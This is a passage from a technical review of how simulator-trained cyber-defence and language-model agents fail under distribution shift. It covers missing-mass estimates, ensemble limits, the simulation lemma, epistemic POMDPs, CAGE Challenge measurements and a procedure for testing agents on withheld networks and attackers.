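Nobody can compute this without knowing the $p_j$. But the developers can count $K_1$, the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once. For outcome $j$ the probability of that is $n p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Summing over all outcomes and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}].$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of draws whose outcome occurred only once in the sample. On average, it equals the missing mass of a sample one draw smaller and overstates that of the full sample by at most $1/n$. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, treat it as a leave-one-out estimate. They set aside each draw in turn and check whether its outcome appears among the others. The outcome is missing from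 the others exactly when it occurred once, so the share of such draws estimates how often a new draw would produce an outcome not yet seen.

The missing mass also stays close to its average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$ on the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by $\varepsilon$ or more after $n$ draws. For 10,000 draws and an excess of 0.03, the bound is about one in 8,000.

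Suppose an assessor runs a finished policy through 10,000 separate simulated episodes and picks one transition at random from each, because neighbouring steps in an episode are not independent. If 20 of these transitions occur only once in the sample, the estimated chance that the next one will be new is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A monitor that flagged every unseen transition would raise false alarms in the simulator at about the same rate.

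The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the next draw comes from the same one. Let $q_j$ be the probability of outcome $j$ at run time. An authentication breach has $p_j = 0$ in a simulator that only produces denial-of-service attacks, so it adds nothing to either sum above. As $n$ grows, the Good–Turing estimate falls toward zero, while the chance of meeting something unseen at run time falls only to

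$$\sum_{j:\,p_j=0} q_j.$$

If 2% of transitions at run time belong to breaches, that chance never drops below 2%, which is ten times the assessor's estimate. The same count made on records from the real network would be evidence about that network, as long as it and its attackers stayed the same.

### Measured variation in CAGE Challenge 4

The audit by Rice and colleagues contains measurements of several of these sources for one defender, KEEP.

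KEEP chooses its actions at random, using probabilities it has learned, so its score varies even on the same networks. Its mean score over 100 episodes against the standard attacker has a standard error of about 6.3 points. This is sampling error from evaluating one finished policy, and running 400 episodes would halve it. About 89% of the variance between episodes comes from the policy's random choices and what follows from them, and the rest comes from differences between the generated networks. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 networks. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order may be due to chance.

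Rice and colleagues also retrained KEEP from scratch, after repairing faults in its published training code. Three runs with different random seeds finished at −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread of 126.7 points. Each figure averages four evaluations, so most of the spread comes from training. A new seed changes both the network's starting values and the simulated episodes it learns from, so the spread combines training variability with data variability. Two of the three runs were still improving when they stopped, so part of the spread may reflect differences in learning speed. Testing only one trained copy reveals none of this variation, however many episodes the test has.

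Another test used an altered attacker that has the same actions as the standard one but uses them more aggressively. For example, once it has root control of a host in an unexplored subnet, it uses 95% of its moves to disrupt operations or degrade services, compared with 50% for the standard attacker. It also prefers to return to hosts it already controls. Against this attacker, KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65.

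The drop of 928 points comes from one particular domain shift. It is far too large to be sampling error, even with a standard error of 32.4 points against the new attacker. More episodes against the standard attacker would not have revealed it. The effect varies by shift, and against eight other scripted attackers KEEP scored between −98.52 and −205.66, doing better against seven of them than against the standard attacker.

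However, KEEP's training does not account for all of the 928 points, since a more aggressive attacker would increase any defender's losses. When the scripted supervisor gave orders only to idle agents, it recovered 67.3% of the added loss. At least that much was therefore avoidable, though only because the supervisor could see the true state of the network, which no real defender can. When Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against the new attacker, the gains were smaller, averaging about 72, 109 and 26 points in three separate runs.

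Adding 6.3, 126.7 and 928 would not give KEEP's total uncertainty, because 6.3 is a standard error, 126.7 is the range of three results, and 928 is a difference between two averages. They also affect one another, as the rise in the standard error from 6.3 to 32.4 under the new attacker shows. Another retrained copy might lose far more or far less than 928 points to that attacker. To find out, an assessor would have to test each of several trained copies against each of several attackers.

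Scores also depend on how the agent selects actions. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling one at random, the same trained policy scored −552.22 on the same networks against the standard attacker. This difference is not an environment gap, because the environment had not changed, and it is not sampling error, because more episodes would not remove it. An assessor therefore has to test the agent with the action-selection method it will use at runtime.

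### Why reported uncertainty can stay low

A confidence interval describes what would happen if someone drew the data again from the same source. In the alert example, every repetition would go back to the simulator, so the interval cannot reflect the real network. Conformal prediction has the same limitation. It builds ranges that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, without assuming the shape of the distribution, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that its guarantee still requires the test case to come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

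Another common approach is the ensemble, in which developers train several models and take their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In the usual kind, a deep ensemble, all members learn from the same data and differ only in random influences such as their starting values. If $\theta$ stands for a randomly chosen member and $\hat y$ for its prediction, the variance splits into

$$\text{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(\hat y \mid x, \theta)] + \text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x, \theta]),$$

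where the first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second, the disagreement, is the epistemic one. Ten models that have each learned from a million simulated alerts will all predict a rate very close to 0.95. Their disagreement will be close to zero, and all ten will be wrong by 0.35 on the real network.

Jiménez and colleagues show that even with infinitely many members, a deep ensemble captures only procedural uncertainty, missing both the variation that other datasets would have caused and any bias that the members share. They trained a ten-member ensemble on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In one region, where the true curve was hard to learn and the data contained almost no noise, the members' predictions agreed but were wrong, and the ensemble counted the error as noise in the data. The researchers found the same problem with other methods and on a real dataset.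 They recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

There is also a limit to how much disagreement can contribute. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that when the estimate uses entropy, $M$ equally weighted models can add at most $\log M$ of epistemic uncertainty, however unusual the input. They trained five models to recognise the animals and vehicles in a standard image collection, then mixed in photographs of house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the familiar images. In practice, the limit matters less than the possibility that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, because they would then disagree too little to approach it.

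Disagreement within an ensemble does sometimes rise when conditions change. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports that severely blurring brain scans raised the disagreement among three models that outline tumours by about 31%, but barely changed a single model's confidence. In robotics, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports that a single network trained to estimate the evidence behind its own predictions gave better-calibrated uncertainty under changed conditions than an ensemble did.

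These results do not contradict the theory. Blurring changes the input, and models that agree on sharp images may disagree on blurred ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that developers have to test whether they do, because an ensemble does not explicitly compare a new input with the training data. In the alert example, the models have no such change to react to, because a silent host looks the same on the real network as in the simulator and differs only in the chance that it is compromised.

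### When a gap becomes sampling error

More training data of the same kind does reduce the effect of a gap when the runtime environment comes from the same population as the training environments and the agent has trained in many of them. The runtime environment is then one more draw from that population, and its difference from the others is ordinary sampling error. The sample size is the number of environments, regardless of how many steps the agent takes in each.

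Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, turned this into a guarantee for robots. Their method produces a probability distribution over policies, and their guarantees belong to a family of bounds that includes this one, which Haußmann and colleagues quote:

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$R(Q)$ is the expected cost in a new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r(Q)$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments. $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over policies before and after training, and the KL term measures how much training changed the distribution. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

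With $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is at least 0.066 for 1,000 environments, 0.19 for 100, and 1.6 for one. Since the cost cannot exceed 1, the bound for a single environment is uninformative, even if the agent has taken a billion steps there.

Using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, Majumdar and colleagues guaranteed that a simulated ground robot would cross new courses without a collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. The guaranteed rate for a small drone was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 physical test flights. The guarantees cover only new simulated courses, so the flights are separate and fairly weak evidence that the simulator was good enough.

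An agent that keeps replaying the same few game levels also tends to learn shortcuts specific to them, as Bertran and Phielipp (2020) show in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They too give bounds that depend on the number of levels.

KEEP's published training code had this weakness, because it trained on a single network layout. Rice and colleagues compared single-layout training with training on fresh layouts, using one random seed. The single-layout version finished behind, at −387.12 compared with −316.72. But it had been ahead at all four earlier checkpoints they compared, so one seed is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

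It is hard to show that a network defender's runtime environment belongs to the population sampled for training. A real office network falls outside the population produced by the CAGE generator, although a new network from that generator falls within it. A security company with 200 similar customers could train on 50 of their networks, picked at random, and treat the other 150 as draws from the same population. This would account for differences in layout, software and users, but not for attackers, who can study the defence and then choose a method that was absent from all 50 training networks.

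## Tracing an error through the agent's decisions

If a sensor detects 60% of intrusions but an agent assumes it detects 95%, any harm comes through the agent's decisions. The agent uses the wrong rate to judge whether a host is clean, acts on that judgement, and then observes only what that action reveals. The error can grow or shrink at each of these steps.

### From a silent sensor to a missed intruder

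Suppose one host in a hundred is compromised and clean hosts never raise alerts. An agent checks a host several times and gets no alert. Let $p$ be the chance of compromise before the checks and $q$ the chance that a check on a compromised host produces an alert. After $k$ silent checks, Bayes' rule puts the chance of compromise at

$$\frac{p(1-q)^k}{p(1-q)^k + (1-p)}.$$

The agent learned in its simulator that $q = 0.95$, but on the real network $q = 0.60$.

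| Silent checks | Agent's estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 620 |
| 3 | 1 in 790,000 | 1 in 1,550 |

After each silent check, the agent should divide the odds of compromise by 2.5, but it divides them by 20. Its error therefore grows eightfold per check, and after three checks its estimate of the odds is about 500 times too low.

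The correct column assumes that the sensor misses intrusions independently from one check to the next. If instead 40% of hosts lack monitoring software and the rest always raise an alert during an intrusion, the second and third silent checks add no information. The right answer then stays at 1 in 250, and the agent is off by a factor of about 3,000.

Most learned policies don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but in a simulator with a 95% alert rate, the policies that earn the most reward act as though they did.

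The error makes the agent skip analyses that it should run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent eventually loses 10,000 points if an intruder goes undetected, 1 point for each closer analysis of the host, and 20 points for restoring the host. The closer analysis also detects 60% of intruders, although the agent assumes 95%. After three silent checks, the first analysis is actually worth about 3.9 points, so the agent should run it. If it finds nothing, a second is worth about 1.6 points and a third only 0.6, so the agent should stop after two. But the agent estimates that even the first is worth about 0.01 points, so it runs none. Restoring the host would be a mistake on either estimate.

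So the wrong alert rate leads the agent to skip investigative actions that use few resources and could have exposed the error. About 1% of intruders on such hosts would escape detection if the agent ran the two extra analyses. Without them, 6.4% escape, while the agent's model predicts one in 8,000.

The missing analysis also affects what the agent observes next. If the agent kept checking, it would soon correct its error, because a compromised host has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing ten checks without an alert, and a single alert proves a compromise when there are no false alerts. Stopping the checks gives the intruder time to move. In the two-machine office, an attacker on the laptop has a 30% chance per step of reaching the server, or 83% over five steps.

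A late alert may not help either if false alerts are possible. If clean hosts raise an alert in 5% of checks, a host that raises an alert after three silent checks has a 1 in 110 chance of being compromised. The agent would calculate that chance as 1 in 36,000 and probably ignore the alert.

The error can persist even if the developers re-estimate the alert rate from the agent's own records. Intruders that the agent never found do not appear in those records as missed alerts, so the new estimate will also be too high.

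### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much an error in the transition model can reduce long-run reward in any decision process. It compares the same policy in two environments, such as a simulator and a real network. Assume that rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the real probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, and let $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the simulator's version. The mismatch $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of probability, over all states $s$, that the two distributions place on different next states.

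The value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, it can be at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s').$$

The simulator's value $\hat V$ satisfies the same equation with $\hat P$. Subtracting one from the other and regrouping gives

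$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,[V(s') - \hat V(s')] + \gamma \sum_{s'} [P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)]\,V(s').$$

The first sum is an average of the gaps at the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest gap, $\Delta$. The second sum moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability between states whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

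$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a 1% mismatch, this is 99 out of a possible 100.

The square in the denominator appears because the mismatch can cause an error at any step, and each error can affect the rest of the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward are less severe. If the simulator's transitions are right but every reward is off by 0.01, the value is off by at most 1 point.

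A second argument gives a smaller bound. Start the policy in both environments at once and let the two runs share their random draws as far as possible, which is known as a coupling. At each step, two runs that are still in the same state can move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They are therefore still together after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. While they are together they earn the same rewards, and once they separate they differ by at most 1 point per step. The gap is then at most

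$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which comes to 49.75 for the same 1% mismatch.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived this formula by tracking how much the two distributions over states overlap, and proved that no smaller bound holds in general. The usual bound is loose because it adds another 1% of error at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. The two bounds are close for a mismatch of 0.1%, where the usual bound is 9.9 points and theirs is 9.0. For a mismatch of 2%, the usual bound is 198 points, which exceeds the largest possible loss, and theirs is 66.

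Both bounds apply to a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that a developer who picks the best policy in the simulator can lose up to twice as much, because the simulator may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the chosen one. With a 1% mismatch, their bound allows a loss of 99.5 points out of 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that further progress has to come from how developers train simulators, since the bound cannot be tightened.

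### Why these are worst cases

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with a two-state example. In one environment, the agent stays in a good state forever and earns 1 point per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance per step of falling permanently into a bad state, where it earns no points. The first environment is worth 100 points to the agent and the second is worth 50.25.

In most systems, the agent can recover from a mistake. If it has a 10% chance per step of returning from the bad state to the good one, the loss falls from 49.75 points without recovery to about 8.3. If the chance is 50%, the loss is about 1.9 points. The mismatch is 1% in all three cases, so the agent's recovery time matters most here.

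The lemma also applies the largest mismatch to every state. If the alert counts as part of the next state, the alert-rate example has a mismatch of 35% on compromised hosts and none on clean ones. The smaller bound then allows a loss of about 97 points, even on a network where intrusions are rare and easy to reverse. An assessor will usually learn more by measuring how often the agent reaches states where the model is wrong and how long it stays there.

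For agents that learn from recorded data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma with two terms, one for the learned model's error and one that grows as the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. An agent trained on records of cautious human operators may therefore model what they did accurately but predict the results of its own bolder actions poorly.

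Feedback corrects an error if later observations differ depending on whether the agent was wrong, the agent responds to that difference, and the damage is still reversible. A defender that restores a compromised host a few steps late may lose little, but if the intruder has already copied the payroll database, restoring the host will not undo the theft.

### A defender that keeps the wrong strategy

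The winning entry in CAGE Challenge 2, from Cardiff University, has one specialist policy for the B_line attacker and another for Meander. According to Potteiger and colleagues, it scans the network for the first three steps, decides which attacker it faces, and uses the matching policy for the rest of the episode.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this defender against slower attackers without retraining it. Sleepy-B-Line and Sleepy-Meander follow the original scripts but have a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. The researchers compare this to training a defender against automated attackers and then having it face a slower human attacker.

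Against Sleepy-Meander, the Cardiff defender selected its B_line specialist, and in the worst case the defender's score worsened by 1,982%. In 100-step episodes, it loses 16.60 points to the ordinary Meander, and a loss 1,982% larger would be about 346 points. Sleepy-Meander made half as many moves as Meander but did far more damage because the defender was using a policy meant for a different opponent.

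King and colleagues do not say why the slower attacker led to the wrong choice. A plausible reason is that Meander leaves fewer traces of its exploration in the first three steps when it skips half its turns. They also do not report a run in which they forced the defender to use the right specialist, so the wrong choice may not account for the whole loss. But the slower attackers were not harder in themselves. The researchers' own defender, which uses a single policy for both scripts, scored about 50% better against Sleepy-B-Line than against B_line, and about the same or slightly better against Sleepy-Meander than against Meander. (King and colleagues also tested their defenders on changed networks.)

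A defender can correct an early mistake by continuing to check which attacker it faces. Potteiger and colleagues compared three defenders against RedSwitch, an attacker that switched from the Meander strategy to B_line between steps 10 and 30. The Cardiff defender, which identifies the attacker only once, lost an average of 32.03 points. A defender that inferred the attacker's strategy from the five most recent observations lost 19.56. A third, which received immediate notice of the switch from the simulator, lost 17.84. Repeated checking therefore achieved about 88% of the reduction in losses that immediate notice provided.

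Conditions were favourable for this correction. The part of the agent that recognises strategies was trained on observations labelled with the attacker's true strategy, and it had to choose between only two labels, both familiar from training. It would still output one of those labels if it were given an authentication breach.

### When a fully observed task becomes partly hidden

Standard training gives an agent little reason to learn this kind of correction. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. In its training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the best policy there is to rely on the map. In a new zoo it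 may misread the map, and if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is formally a fully observed decision process. But the robot has not trained on enough maps to read every new one correctly, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. It can arise without any environment gap, even when the new zoos come from the same population as the training zoos.

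The researchers tested the idea with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. If the guess is correct, the episode ends. If it is wrong, the agent loses a point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a common reinforcement learning method. To rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, they gave the agent a record of every possible guess for every training picture.

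The trained agent always gave the same label to the same picture, so with a new picture it was either right the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two variants that performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. Both did better than the trained agent on new pictures.

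Suppose the first guess is wrong for 10% of new pictures. An agent that repeats its wrong guess loses 20 points on each of those, or 2 points per picture on average. Guessing at random loses about 0.9 points per picture. Elimination loses at most 0.9, since there are only nine wrong labels, and usually much less because the right label tends to be near the top of the list.

A network defender in CAGE Challenge 2 could fail in the same way. A policy that wrongly chooses Remove against an intruder with root control may choose it again at the next step if the observation has not changed and the policy has no memory of the failed attempt.

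Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be what the agent saw in training and $\mathcal{P}(M)$ a prior, which gives the probability of each possible environment $M$ before training. Bayes' rule combines them into $\mathcal{P}(M \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability of each environment given the training evidence. At the start of each episode, the process draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state $s$ but not which environment it is in. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, its score in the epistemic POMDP is

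$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mathcal{P}(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\,[J_M(\pi)].$$

A policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP is also its expected reward when the agent runs in its real environment, so the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is the best one to deploy given what the agent could have learned.

Such a policy generally needs memory, because what happens during the episode is evidence about the hidden environment. In the guessing game, the best policy is to eliminate labels that have proved wrong. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, with each label's probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being right. With two possible labels at 90% and 10%, it should choose the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for elimination. If it always chose the more likely label and that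 label was wrong, it would repeat the same wrong guess forever.

The best policy may even avoid every action that would be best if the agent knew its environment. In one of the paper's examples, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. An agent without memory should choose the third, although it is not the best action in either environment. A defender that does not know which of two accounts an intruder is using may face a similar choice if locking the wrong one does serious harm.

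The epistemic POMDP is equivalent to deployment only if the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment is a draw from $\mathcal{P}(M)$. This is a demanding assumption for a network defender. If the prior covers only denial-of-service attacks, it gives breaches zero probability, and under Bayes' rule no observation can raise that probability. During a breach, the agent would keep revising its beliefs about which denial-of-service attack it faces.

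Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. In tests on four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided the decline. The researchers call LEEP a crude approximation because it represents the possible environments by only a few samples, all drawn from the training levels.

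### How uncertainty accumulates in language-model agents

Agents built on language models have a memory because each decision takes the record of earlier steps as part of its input. They can use this record to notice a mistake, but the mistake also stays in their input and can influence every later decision.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measured how much of the uncertainty at each step comes from earlier ones. The variance of the decision $y_t$ at step $t$ splits as it does for an ensemble, with earlier decisions in place of ensemble members:

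$$\text{Var}(y_t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}]).$$

The uncertainty in an agent's current decision has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that remains when the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is inherited from those decisions, because different ones would have led to a different choice now. Decisions in text have no ordinary variance, so the researchers estimated corresponding quantities from information theory. They ran each task ten times and sampled ten possible decisions at every step.

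They did this with five language models on tasks in a Linux operating system and on questions that take several searches to answer. The first part contributed substantially in the first few steps, after which the inherited part dominated. On the Linux tasks, they also tested how well their measure separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full measure averaged 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best existing method. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the score by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. For four of the five models, this lowered the score more than leaving out the first part did.

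Some of the growth in the inherited part is expected, because the method adds a term for every earlier decision and the total tends to rise with the number of steps. Duan and colleagues correct for this when they compare runs of different lengths. They also assume that the environment responds in a fixed way to any given series of decisions, so their measure captures only how much the model's own choices vary. Like a deep ensemble, it can miss a consistent wrong assumption.

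It is also unclear how much such methods help in general. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested scores modelled on SAUP, an earlier method that weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation. In each of 15 test settings, none beat the best simple score for that setting. These scores adapted SAUP to the available data, and the paper does not treat the result as evidence against the original method.

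Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured errors themselves over much longer runs. Their two agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household, for up to 50 steps per episode. One agent used Qwen3.5-9B and played 512 episodes. The other used Llama-3.1-8B, and the analysis covers 416 of its episodes. Both played the same 134 games, most of them several times. A planning program in the simulator calculated how many steps remained to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. At every step, the model's output included a stated confidence in the action and an estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed.

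Multiplying the success rates of individual steps poorly predicted how many episodes would stay free of errors. For Qwen, it predicted that 49.0% would have no wrong step in the first 20 and 13.9% would have none in all 50, but the actual figures were 62.2% and 27.4%. The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, but they tended to occur in the same episodes, partly because some games are harder than others. When the researchers compared repeats of the same game, the correlation between a wrong step and earlier errors fell from 0.079 to 0.035, barely distinguishable from zero. With a stricter definition that required each step to make progress, it was 0.395. For Llama, the first definition gave no clear correlation and the stricter one gave 0.265.

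So an error does seem to make further errors more likely. The first error also tended to come early and with high confidence:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average stated confidence in that action | 86% | 84% |
| Errors after which the remaining plan returned to its earlier length | 60% | 63% |
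| Episodes with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

In most cases the agent got back to where it had been before its first error, but it rarely completed the task. Later errors and the 50-step limit are likely reasons. The table does not show that the first error caused the failure, since errors are also more common in hard games.

The agents' chances of success fell during the run, but their estimates of those chances did not fall as much. Qwen's estimate was on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Llama's was 30 points too high in the first ten steps and 83 points too high in the last ten. An average over the whole run would hide much of Qwen's error, because its early and late errors partly cancel.

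For Qwen, the step number alone predicted an episode's success better than the model's own forecast did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533. Llama's forecast scored 0.293, so it tended to be higher in episodes that failed. Both models are small. When Lin and colleagues gave the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 research questions, with at most six steps for each, its forecasts distinguished successes from failures better than the step number did. They were still 25 points too high in the early steps and 61 points too high in the late ones, although the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

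## Testing on withheld networks and attackers

Most learned policies do not forecast their own success, and the language-model agents that do were far too optimistic late in their runs. An assessor therefore has to measure how an agent performs in environments it has never seen, usually by keeping some environments out of training and running the trained agent in them.

Nyberg and colleagues note that projects commonly test an agent on the same problem it trained on, which researchers call singleton testing. Singleton testing can confirm that the agent has learned its task, but it does not test how the agent responds to a change. Unlike chess, network defence has no single set of rules. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) describe it as a range of games that differ in the attacker's methods, the network and its purpose, and the defender's actions and goals.

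In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) reported an early test on withheld environments. They had taken second place in CAGE Challenge 2 with a large group of policies that voted on each action. They tested this entry and their other designs on altered networks and against an unfamiliar attacker. All the designs did worse on the altered networks, by amounts that depended on the alteration. They also did worse against the new attacker, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

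### The test procedure

The inventory supplies the properties to test, such as the order of the machines in the agent's input, the size of the network or the attacker's route. For each one, the assessor can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the property's possible values into some for training and some for testing.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the scoring, the length of an episode and the way the agent selects actions.
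3. Train several copies of the agent from different random seeds.
4. Run each finished copy in a familiar setting, as a control, and then in the withheld ones, with no further learning.
5. Report both scores for each copy, along with the difference between them.

Testing the agent in the familiar setting as a control shows whether it cannot cope with the change or never learned the task. Either kind of agent does badly in the withheld setting, but only one that learned the task does well in the familiar setting.

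Several copies are necessary because training results vary from run to run. The three retrained copies of KEEP differed by 126.7 points in an unchanged environment. Testing the same copies on both familiar and withheld networks removes much of this variation from the comparison. In an invented example, three copies score −60, −75 and −90 on familiar networks and −95, −108 and −127 on withheld ones. The drops are 35, 33 and 37 points, so the average drop of 35 has a standard error of about 1.2. If the developers had trained a separate set of three copies for each test, the same six scores would give a standard error of about 12.7.

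A withheld network may also be harder for any defender to protect than the training network. To control for this, Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, trained a defender on the CAGE Challenge 2 network, ran it on versions with user machines added or removed, and compared it with defenders trained on each version. Median scores were similar, so in a typical episode the original defender lost little by being unfamiliar with the network. Its scores varied more on the versions that differed most from the original network.

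An unfamiliar attacker can be easier for the agent than a familiar one. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a defender on a modified CAGE Challenge 2 network. The copies lost an average of 588 points to the familiar attacker, which wandered through the network, but 295 to 317 points to three withheld attackers that took direct routes to chosen servers. A defender that only monitored the network lost about 4,040 points to the direct attackers and 3,199 to the wanderer, so the direct attackers were not weak.

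However, the main score left out three important servers, which handled logins, the database and the website. On a separate measure of damage to these servers, where 0 means no damage, the trained defender scored 0.61 against the wanderer, the same as the defender that only monitored. Against the direct attacker that sought confidential data, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.85 for monitoring alone. The trained defender hardly protected these servers against either attacker, which the main score did not show.

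### Changing one property at a time

If an assessor changes the network's size, its addresses and the attacker together, a drop in score could come from any of the three. The effects can also cancel, so an agent that loses 40 points on a larger network and gains 40 against a slower attacker will appear unaffected when it faces both. The Cardiff defender's wrong choice of specialist could be traced to the slowed attackers because the network had stayed the same. The network also stayed the same when the attacker was altered in CAGE Challenge 4.

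Testing properties one at a time can also miss failures, because an agent may cope with each of two changes but fail when they occur together. Ten properties with two values each give 1,024 combinations, which is usually too many to test, but only 45 pairs of properties. An assessor can test each property on its own and then the pairs that seem most likely to interact, such as a high false-alarm rate and a large number of users.

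A test in a cyber range is closer to deployment, but it changes many things at once. Nyberg and colleagues ran one and got a realistic total score, but then had to examine what had gone wrong to find the separate causes.

### New networks and reordered machines

King and colleagues withheld entire networks from training. They used Yawning Titan, a simulator that represents a network as a random graph, a set of machines with randomly placed links. Each policy trained for 5 million steps on a single network, then defended 50 new networks of the same size for ten episodes each. A score of 1 means the attacker compromised no machines.

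| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of machines | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Graph, fixed order | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| Graph, any order | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| Graph, any order, with a summary of the whole network | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |

The last three policies use a graph neural network, which describes each machine by combining its features with those of the machines linked to it. The fixed-order policy still ties what it learned to positions in the list of machines, while the other two make the same calculation for every machine.

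In Section 3's terms, training on a single network guarantees almost nothing about performance on new ones. The any-order policies could still do well because their designers had built in the correct assumption that a machine's position in a list has no meaning. Taking a graph as input is not enough by itself to make a policy work on new networks. An earlier graph-based design, which King and colleagues adapted for the comparison, did about as well as theirs in training but scored −0.039 on new networks of 20 machines.

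Training on 40 machines gave the best result. King and colleagues suggest that the larger network gave the policy more varied experience, which forced it to learn more general behavior. But each column depends on a single training network, and another network of the same size might have given a different result. The table also omits scores on the training networks, so readers can compare the policies on new networks but can't tell how much each policy's score dropped from training.

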